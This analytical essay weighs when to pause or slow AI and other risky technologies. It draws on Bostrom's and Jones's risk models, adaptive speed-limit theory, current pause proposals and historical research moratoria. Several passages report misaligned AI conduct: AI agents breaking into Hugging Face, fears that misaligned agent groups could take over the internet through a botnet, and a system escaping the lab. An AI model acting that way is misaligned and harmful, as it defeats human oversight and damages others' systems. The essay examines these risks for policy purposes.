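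Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon. A better life after the launch makes people less willing to wait. The last row accounts for the fact that few people would bet their life on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

The waits look moderate, but people would still accept high risks at the end of them. Under the assumptions in the last row, someone who starts with a risk of 80 percent waits 12.5 years and then launches with a 21 percent chance of killing everyone. The results also become unstable when safety progress is slow. With progress of 1 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years, moving down the rows.

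The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier one. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, his formula implies that someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of 48 percent, and someone with 60 years left only 13 percent. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the wait for everyone.

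### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the real system exists, and this changes the advice about when to wait. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5 percent a year. Once the system is available, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for another year, before progress slows again. The best pause after the system becomes available is nine months if the starting risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

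If people could also shorten the first five years, the best policy in both cases would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which here means building the system at once and then pausing for 1.3 years.

At the rates in this scenario, a world that starts with a 50 percent risk and takes the full five years launches after 6.3 years with a risk of about 20 percent. If it hurries, it launches after 1.3 years with a risk of about 26 percent. Hurrying brings the launch forward by five years but adds six percentage points of extinction risk. The reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" implies that avoiding those six points would justify a delay of 60 million years.

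Unlike Gan's model, this one also assumes that a finished system poses no danger before launch. If the system could escape from the laboratory, or someone could steal it, hurrying to build it would look less attractive.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns against assuming that somebody can simply choose the launch date, and lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, and people might then decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Badly written rules might replace safety work with paperwork. An exemption for national security might move research into the military, where outsiders see less of it and destructive uses get more attention. If a pause caused a recession, people could come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources. Even an unsuccessful campaign could do damage, because people who warned of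 a catastrophe that never came would lose credibility.

He gives no probabilities for these, and some could have the opposite effect. An early pause might make a second one easier, since governments would already have the inspectors and the legal powers. Bostrom mentions that a failed campaign could increase funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative. The list is most useful to someone designing a pause, who can leave out the military exemption or time the pause later. It doesn't show whether the average pause does more good than harm.

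### What extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones looked at income as well as length of life. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes and then stop.

When to stop depends on the value of a year of life. In the United States that is about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. In Jones's model, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, people become more cautious as they get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

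How soon they get there depends on what economists call *γ* (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2. With *γ* at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not start at all with either value of *γ*.

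In a second model, society faces a single risk at the moment it adopts AI, and either accepts it or does without. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If extra consumption loses value quickly, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. But a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying, and neither loses value as people get richer. So the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medical advances that extend life.

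One of Jones's results seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste," but his model assumes that society must take the gamble now or lose the benefits forever. When he gives the future much more weight, keeps *γ* at 2 and lets AI halve the death rate, the highest acceptable risk with unlimited consumption rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. If people could have the same medicine 20 years later at a fraction of the risk, concern for future generations would be a reason to wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to Jones's model, and after a 2025 correction to the code, the results showed that some pausing was best in certain cases.

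Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up." In an interview for *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024), he cautioned that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

### Whose gamble is it?

Jones also told Gilson that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a few people have no right to take such a risk for everyone else. Requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, which he admits goes a bit too far, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist."

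The surgery analogy is weak on consent. A patient has the right to refuse even a promising operation, but here all eight billion people would undergo it at once, including those who had refused.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. That is a guess, but many people do care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether humanity has a future. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but only those now alive, and argues that it roughly cancels out because the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want a quick cure for their grandparents.

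Counting expected life-years also makes a 20 percent chance that everybody dies as bad as the certain death of 20 percent of the population. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure can stand for the share of people killed, and Jones notes that the two cases are equivalent in his own model. Hardly anyone would approve of killing 1.6 billion people to give the rest a longer life. The equivalent gamble in Bostrom's model is arguably worse, since it might leave nobody to carry on.

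Even a modest concern for later generations is a reason to wait much longer before launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and safety progress cuts it by a tenth each year, life expectancy is highest with a launch in 9.4 years. People would then have an average of about 910 years to live, and the launch would carry a 19 percent risk. Waiting 20 years instead would shorten that average by about a tenth and lower the risk to 6 percent. The loss is small relative to the gain in safety because life expectancy changes slowly near its peak, while the risk is still falling fast.

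Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, says the best date all things considered would depend on factors he left out, and denies that the analysis supports any particular policy. He had planned a companion analysis that minimized existential risk but set it aside for future work, "which might never get done." Häggström finds these disclaimers too convenient because they let Bostrom disown the conclusion if anyone challenges it, while policymakers may remember only the slogan. Häggström has a point about how people will use the paper. That doesn't make its arithmetic wrong, but a government has to consider more than the arithmetic covers.

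### How much does selectivity save?

All of these figures concern a technology that might abolish most disease, and most candidates for restraint have no such potential. In Bostrom's simplest formula, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/40, or zero, if a technology adds nothing to the average life, and 0.2 percent if it adds a month. Even someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has no reason to hurry toward mirror bacteria, and the millions of deaths from disease each year are no argument against restraint in that case.

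AI is the difficult case, but a selective pause may sacrifice fewer benefits there too. In a September 2026 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for a pause confined mainly to the use of AI in AI research, chip design and related programming. Such a pause could even speed up other fields for a while, because companies now devote enormous amounts of data, computing power and staff time to automating AI research and could redirect them to biology or materials science. He guesses that a model trained only for biology, on the budget of a current leading model, would be 10 to 100 times more capable in that field.

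If he is right, restraint would partly offset its own harm, because better medicine would mean fewer deaths during the wait. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment expected within five years that would slow age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of death than they now face in 10. In the scenario where the system is five years away and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old once the system exists. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people.

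Millidge gives no measurements to support the factor of 10 to 100. Companies train general models partly because skills learned in one field help in others, and he concedes that in the long run a pause on general progress would slow everything else down. He also concedes that his version would be harder to enforce than a limit on large data centers. Inspectors would have to check what goes into each training run, and a developer could always claim that exercises in AI research make a model better at biology.

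His treatment of misuse is less convincing. He accepts that a powerful biology model could help someone make a deadly virus but thinks existing laws can handle the threat, as they did when search engines made such knowledge easier to find. But engineered pandemics are one of the leading existential risks, and a pause that moved the industry's resources into biology could increase the background danger in the meantime, so the plan would need its own restrictions on the most dangerous biological work.

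### Could a pause become permanent?

Some opponents of an AI pause argue that it would drive investors away, and that once the money and the specialists had gone, nobody might be able or willing to start again. Losing investment would also hurt the safety research that is supposed to justify the wait, because AI companies pay for much of it. In Bostrom's models, there is no good reason for a temporary delay if safety research stops, and people should launch either at once or never.

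How much investment would disappear depends on what the pause covers. A ban on all training would remove most of the reason to build new data centers. Under a rule like Millidge's, companies could still sell their existing products and develop specialized ones, which he thinks would also eliminate their strongest motive for cheating. Investors who had been counting on superintelligence would still lose money, but the remaining industry would be profitable and have good reason to press for an end to the pause.

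A pause could also become permanent if its end kept being postponed. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even without such weakness of will, the decision might always lie with people who are neither old nor ill and who would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. By the time those decades had passed, a new generation would be in the same position.

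If humanity can't reach its potential without a technology, permanently banning it is itself an existential catastrophe. The risk that a pause becomes permanent should then be weighed against the risk of going ahead. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from AI from 20 to 10 percent. If the pause ends, it raises the chance of a good future from 80 to 90 percent, but if there is more than an 11 percent chance that it never ends, it does more harm than good. A pause that cuts the risk only from 5 to 4 percent isn't worth even a 2 percent chance of permanence. A permanent ban on mirror bacteria would hardly matter, because humanity can probably reach its potential without them.

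Nobody knows how likely a pause is to become permanent. Many countries ban human cloning and show no sign of ever allowing it, but people never expected cloning to cure most diseases or win wars. A permanent halt to AI would require every capable country to keep enforcing it for centuries, even as chips got cheaper and the potential gains remained obvious. People who believe nobody can enforce a pause should therefore worry less that it will last forever. Both fears could come true only in part, for instance if law-abiding countries gave up AI for good while others kept developing it in secret.

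The danger that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who pauses and why. Bostrom considers it greatest under a strictly enforced worldwide prohibition, since development could not continue anywhere. He also considers it greater after a mass movement against AI than after a technical decision by officials. A pause by the leading company alone can't become permanent, because it can't outlast the company's lead, which Bostrom puts at only a few months.

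## What rule should restraint follow, and what should end it?

The formulas in the last two sections start from a known level of risk, but governments have to decide how restraint will work, and when it will end, before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. They can choose among four basic kinds of rule. A ban has no built-in end. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, whatever people have found out by then. A conditional pause ends when someone passes a stated test, such as showing that the technology is safe. A speed limit lets development continue but caps how far it can go each month or year.

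### Option value

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. It matters most when one of the options is irreversible.

Suppose that a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if it is safe, and a loss of 8 in each period if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 10 percent, and nobody can withdraw the technology after launch. Launching now has an expected value of

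0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.2

This is above zero, so a government that had to choose between now and never should launch.

But if scientists will learn during the first period whether the technology is safe, the government can wait and launch only if it is. It gives up the first period's benefit for a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second, an expected value of 0.9. Waiting helps only because the government can then refuse to launch. If it waited and launched regardless, it would get 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is worse than launching now.

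Waiting can be worthwhile even if it probably won't settle the question. If the chance of learning the truth is *p*, and the government launches anyway when it learns nothing, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.8*p*. This is better than launching immediately if *p* is above one in eight.

Sometimes people can discover a danger only by using the technology. In that case, the government can launch it at a tenth of full scale, which is worth 0.01 in the first period. In the second period, there is a 90 percent chance that the government expands to full scale and gains 1, and a 10 percent chance that it finds the danger and is stuck with a loss of 0.8. The expected total is 0.01 + 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.83.

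| Rule | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals it | Nothing reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause one period, then launch regardless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pause until someone shows it is safe | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch a tenth, expand only if it is safe | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The conditional pause is the best rule if waiting produces useful evidence, but it becomes a ban if the only evidence that could end it comes from using the technology. The small launch does well in both cases, so it suits a government that doesn't know whether it will learn from waiting or from use. If nobody can learn anything, launching now is the best choice in this example only because the chance of danger is below one in nine. Above that, a ban would be better.

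A small launch is a good test only if it does little damage. Mirror bacteria released from one laboratory could multiply until they did as much harm as a large release. If a tenth-scale launch did full-scale damage, the value of a speed limit on release would fall from 0.83 to −0.61, which is worse than a ban. Such a limit is therefore little use for things that copy themselves. It makes more sense to pause until scientists have evidence of safety, gathered without creating the organism, as the mirror-life researchers proposed.

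A government can renew a fixed-term pause, which makes it more like a conditional one. But a fixed-term pause ends unless people who want more time win a new decision, whereas a conditional pause continues until developers show that they have met the condition.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that makes many industries more productive but might also cause a disaster. People learn about that danger as time passes, however much they use the technology. In the model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and would grow with productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there would be more harm to avoid. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, since other people bear part of the damage.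 A single rule for all industries helps but usually doesn't fully correct this.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing, which can depend on each other. A ten-year trial with 10 people and a one-month trial with 10,000 might both miss a rare side effect that takes years to appear, while a large, long trial would find it.

Their model has a regulator and a company, and neither knows at the start whether the technology is good or bad for society. In each period the company chooses a level of technology, which can stand for how powerful it is or how widely people use it. The level can never fall. A higher level does more good if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad.

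The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it escapes some of the harm or keeps an unusually large share of the gains. In the two-period example, if the company receives the full benefit but suffers only a quarter of the harm, launching now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 to it, compared with 0.9 for waiting to learn the truth. The company will therefore launch now, although society would do better to wait.

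### What the speed limit guarantees

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive cap, a maximum level of the technology that the regulator sets each period using what it has learned so far. The company can choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose for that period if it controlled development itself, and stops raising the cap if it receives bad news.

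In the two-period example, the first cap would be zero if waiting would reveal the truth. If only use would reveal it, and the smallest informative test were a tenth of full scale, the first cap would be a tenth. The cap can therefore amount to a pause or even a ban when the evidence justifies one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result than the cap across all the things the company might know and all the ways it might like risk more than society does. Because the company might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows, no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by choosing the path of development directly. The rest of the proof shows that the cap always does at least as well as this. The company may go slower than the cap allows, but since it likes risk more than society does, anything that worries it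 enough to hold back is also a good reason for society to want it to.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the rule. If a government threatens to halt all development for ten years when a company crosses some line, the company may not believe it. After the line is crossed, the halt may hurt the public too, so the government has a reason to relent, and the company can foresee this. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a clearly better rule is available for the remaining periods. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent rule that also has the first theorem's guarantee. The regulator never has to keep a promise it regrets, because each cap is the one it wants at the time.

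They also consider a case where a dangerous technology can become safe, for instance because researchers invent a vaccine, and where harms at larger scales are harder to fix. Waiting then gives people time to reduce the danger as well as to learn about it. An adaptive cap that accounts for both has the same two guarantees.

### What the theorems ask of the regulator

These results are useful mainly for choosing the form of a rule, because they assume an unusually capable regulator that can see the company's level of technology, measure it on a single scale and punish any breach. AI has no such agreed scale, as the dispute over perplexity showed. The model also includes only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it obeys the cap.

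The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, which is narrower than uncertainty about the technology. The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is bad and knows how much harm it would do at each level. If the regulator thinks the danger is 1 percent when the evidence justifies 30 percent, it will set the cap too high, and neither theorem protects against that mistake.

In the model, people who discover that a technology is bad can freeze it at its present level and live with the damage. But if the first serious accident could end civilization, the cap has to stay below the level at which such an accident is possible, and regulators have to work out that level from weaker versions of the technology.

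The model also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, which is a strong assumption when companies regulate themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this problem after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Karpf agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and where.

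### How the AI proposals would end

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months." *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a US Senate bill, quotes the terms. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. They gave no date or test for ending the pause beyond the six-month minimum, but they stated a general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

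Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the letter had come too early. They reasoned that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows how quickly a judgment based on the absence of harm can become outdated, though it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have helped.

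A 2025 statement supported by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed. Scientists would also have to reach it without studying a superintelligence, since nobody would be allowed to build one. They could still learn from weaker systems, which the prohibition does not cover, so the prohibition need not become permanent.

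The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, has proposed a broader restraint. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides the proposal into two parts. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop dangerous AI work on demand. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI, lasting until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk." Barnett and Scher think reaching that confidence could take decades of research. They admit that the plan would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

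Someone who rejects the Halt could still want the Off Switch, which has option value even if nobody ever uses it. Many people in the industry agree on that much. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement in July 2026 that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask it to use them yet.

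The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, which is a form of relinquishment. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and could review models. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

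The boundary between the permanent ban and the temporary pause matters a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this describes models already in use. The permanent ban would then cover most of what the temporary pause was supposed to hold back, leaving the new agency little to approve.

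An earlier Senate bill from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. This political condition is easier to verify than scientific consensus. But Congress could pass a weak law, or none at all, regardless of how dangerous AI was.

A pause can also start when a set condition is met. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial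 Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if it outpaced their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honor them. A company that makes such a promise also runs the tests and decides whether its own model has failed, so the promise depends on the company's judgment under commercial pressure.

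### Slowing without stopping

Amodei's plan is the closest of these to a speed limit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
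2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law now makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

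Dario Amodei had proposed that companies wait before using a new model for AI research, and in November he said Anthropic would wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, whereas Amodei was offering to slow to about 85. Häggström supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

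Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, so it shouldn't be judged as his whole plan. But he didn't state any connection between the length of the wait and the time needed to examine a model. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, a cap should depend on what people have learned. A wait that ends after two weeks even if evaluators have found something alarming is a short fixed-term pause, unless another company rule then applies.

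The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a simpler measure, then moving toward rules that work better but are harder to carry out. The first of its four options is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the abilities of leading models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks the US government could require this with almost no preparation. Starting with a pause makes sense where officials cannot yet run an adaptive cap, provided that they spend the pause preparing to run one.

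### Halting and approving

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between "red-lighting", which means halting progress, and "green-lighting", which means approving its resumption. Some advocates of a long pause concentrate on red-lighting and leave green-lighting for later. Carlsmith thinks this is a mistake, partly because countries are less likely to join a restraint that has no plan for ending, and partly because he doubts that a worldwide halt could last for decades. If the halt does break down, people will need to have made progress on safety by then and to have a way of judging it.

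Within one country, approval can work much as it does for aircraft. A company that wants to begin the next stage of development gives a government agency a safety case, which is a documented argument that the work will be safe. The agency examines the company's secrets without passing them to competitors. Because the agency doesn't build AI, it can approve or refuse a project without gaining control of the technology.

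An inspector may be able to confirm that a data center is idle without learning how to build an advanced model, but judging whether the next model would be safe could require detailed knowledge of its design and training. This makes safety judgments much harder between rivals such as the United States and China. If an international agency employed Chinese experts, the US government would assume that anything they saw would reach Beijing, and China would have the same worry about Americans. Leaked methods could also help secret projects advance, which would shorten how long the pause could last.

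Carlsmith considers several ways around the problem. Countries could share all their methods, but the leader would give up its advantage, which its security agencies would find hard to accept. One powerful country could impose restraint on the others and approve only its own projects, but this would concentrate power dangerously. Evaluators who are more neutral, or AI tools that check a safety case without revealing the secrets in it, might also help, but nobody has shown that they would be good enough. Ending an international pause well may therefore be harder than starting one.

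Carlsmith objects to making approval depend on very high absolute standards of safety, such as a formal proof or an overwhelming consensus, because other dangers continue during the wait. He assumes a background risk of about 0.1 percent a year for civilization and 0.75 percent a year for an individual. On those figures, he estimates that delay remains worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks reductions of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

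Weighing each extra year in this way is right in principle, but it requires regulators to estimate how fast the risk is falling, which is even harder than estimating how large it is. Developers would also have an incentive to argue that safety research had stalled. A workable law would probably need fixed safety standards for each stage and scheduled reviews of whether those standards were still worth the delay.

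### "Pause to do what?"

Sanders (2026) called for an immediate pause in *Pause AI Development NOW*, quoting the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel objected that an immediate pause would increase the risk of an AI takeover and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to ensure that the systems about to set off an intelligence explosion were well monitored, aligned with human intentions and able to align their successors. He doubted that a global halt would last and warned that computing capacity would keep accumulating in the meantime.

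The proposals give different answers, and one gives none:

| Proposal | What ends the restraint | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | No stated end; at least six months | Writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit |
| 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Justified confidence, perhaps after decades | Developing a more mature science of AI |
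| Sanders and Casar's pause | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | Setting up that regulator |
| Amodei's pacing | No single end; evaluators confirm each model's safeguards | Studying and aligning current models; public debate |

In his post, Sanders says almost nothing about how to use the pause, but his bill would give the government time to build an agency that could approve or refuse the next stage. Carlsmith thinks other plans neglect this part of restraint. The pause alone would not make any model safer, so companies would still need to do that work before the agency had anything to approve.

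Amodei's answer is closest to what Patel asked for. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. Trying to solve their alignment problems then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight," and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He wants to slow development instead of stopping it because each new generation gives researchers something more realistic to study.

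Patel's worry about timing depends on the same point. A pause that comes too early may use up political support before there is much to learn. But there will be no clear signal of the last safe moment to pause, and in Gan's model pausing somewhat too early does much less harm than pausing too late.

What a pause must permit also depends on how the time will be used. If AI systems are to do much of the safety research, as Carlsmith hopes, researchers need access to capable models and enough computing power to run them. A halt that took both away would have to last much longer, because the work would fall to human researchers, who are few and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would accept a longer halt and want people to use it to enhance human intelligence, because they doubt that even today's geniuses could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade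 if it means altering biological brains. Scanning a brain and running it as a computer program might produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is still a long way off without help from advanced AI, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

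## What happened when research was held back before?

Scientists have held back research several times since 1939, sometimes on their own initiative and sometimes because governments made them. Only one of the five main cases led to a weapon, and nobody has yet had to hold back a technology known to threaten human survival. But the cases show who complied, how people used the pause and what they did when it ended.

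### Fission results, 1939 to 1940

Szilard tried to keep nuclear fission secret and nearly succeeded, unlike his fictional counterpart in Bostrom's thought experiment, who cannot keep a bomb made of glass and metal secret. Under the plan described in Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, physicists would continue experimenting and sending articles to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The journals would delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately in the meantime.

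Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first proposed secrecy. In March 1939, experiments at Columbia showed that splitting a uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington also agreed to cooperate.

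Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They believed in open science and thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. An American press release then misled them into thinking that a group in Washington had already published the main result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter, but the French had several reasons, and any of them might have been enough.

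The attempt lasted about three weeks. Columbia released its papers. On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists sent two separate letters to theirs.

A second attempt succeeded a year later. By then Europe was at war, and physicists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission. The US government declined to impose censorship, so Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded a few colleagues to withhold theirs. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors and offered to have a committee read every fission paper before publication. Within weeks the committee was holding back all the sensitive ones, without government involvement. Breit expected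 to publish them eventually with their original dates, which would have addressed the French worry about credit.

Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for use in a reactor, but their result was withheld. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, so they gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

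The danger was real, since American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. But nobody had used the time to develop protection against such weapons. The physicists who kept the secret went on to help build the bomb, and their silence mainly affected who would get it first.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The next case was a pause in the experiments themselves. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

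Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to combine genes from a bacterium with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later, new enzymes had made it easy for many more laboratories to join almost any pieces of DNA.

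In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists, including the two who had developed the method, asked colleagues worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria, or to other viral DNA. The rest of molecular biology could continue, though the group advised caution about putting animal genes into bacteria.

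Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone observed the moratorium. This can only be known about research done openly, and the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret program that would apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

The moratorium lasted seven months. Three working groups used part of the time to classify the hazards, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They had little new evidence, because the suspended experiments were the ones most likely to provide it. At the meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a new safeguard. In addition to sealed rooms and filters, scientists could use weakened bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, who had stopped some of his own experiments in response to Berg's letter,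 later developed a weakened strain of *E. coli*, and American rules delayed some of the riskier experiments until organisms of this kind were available.

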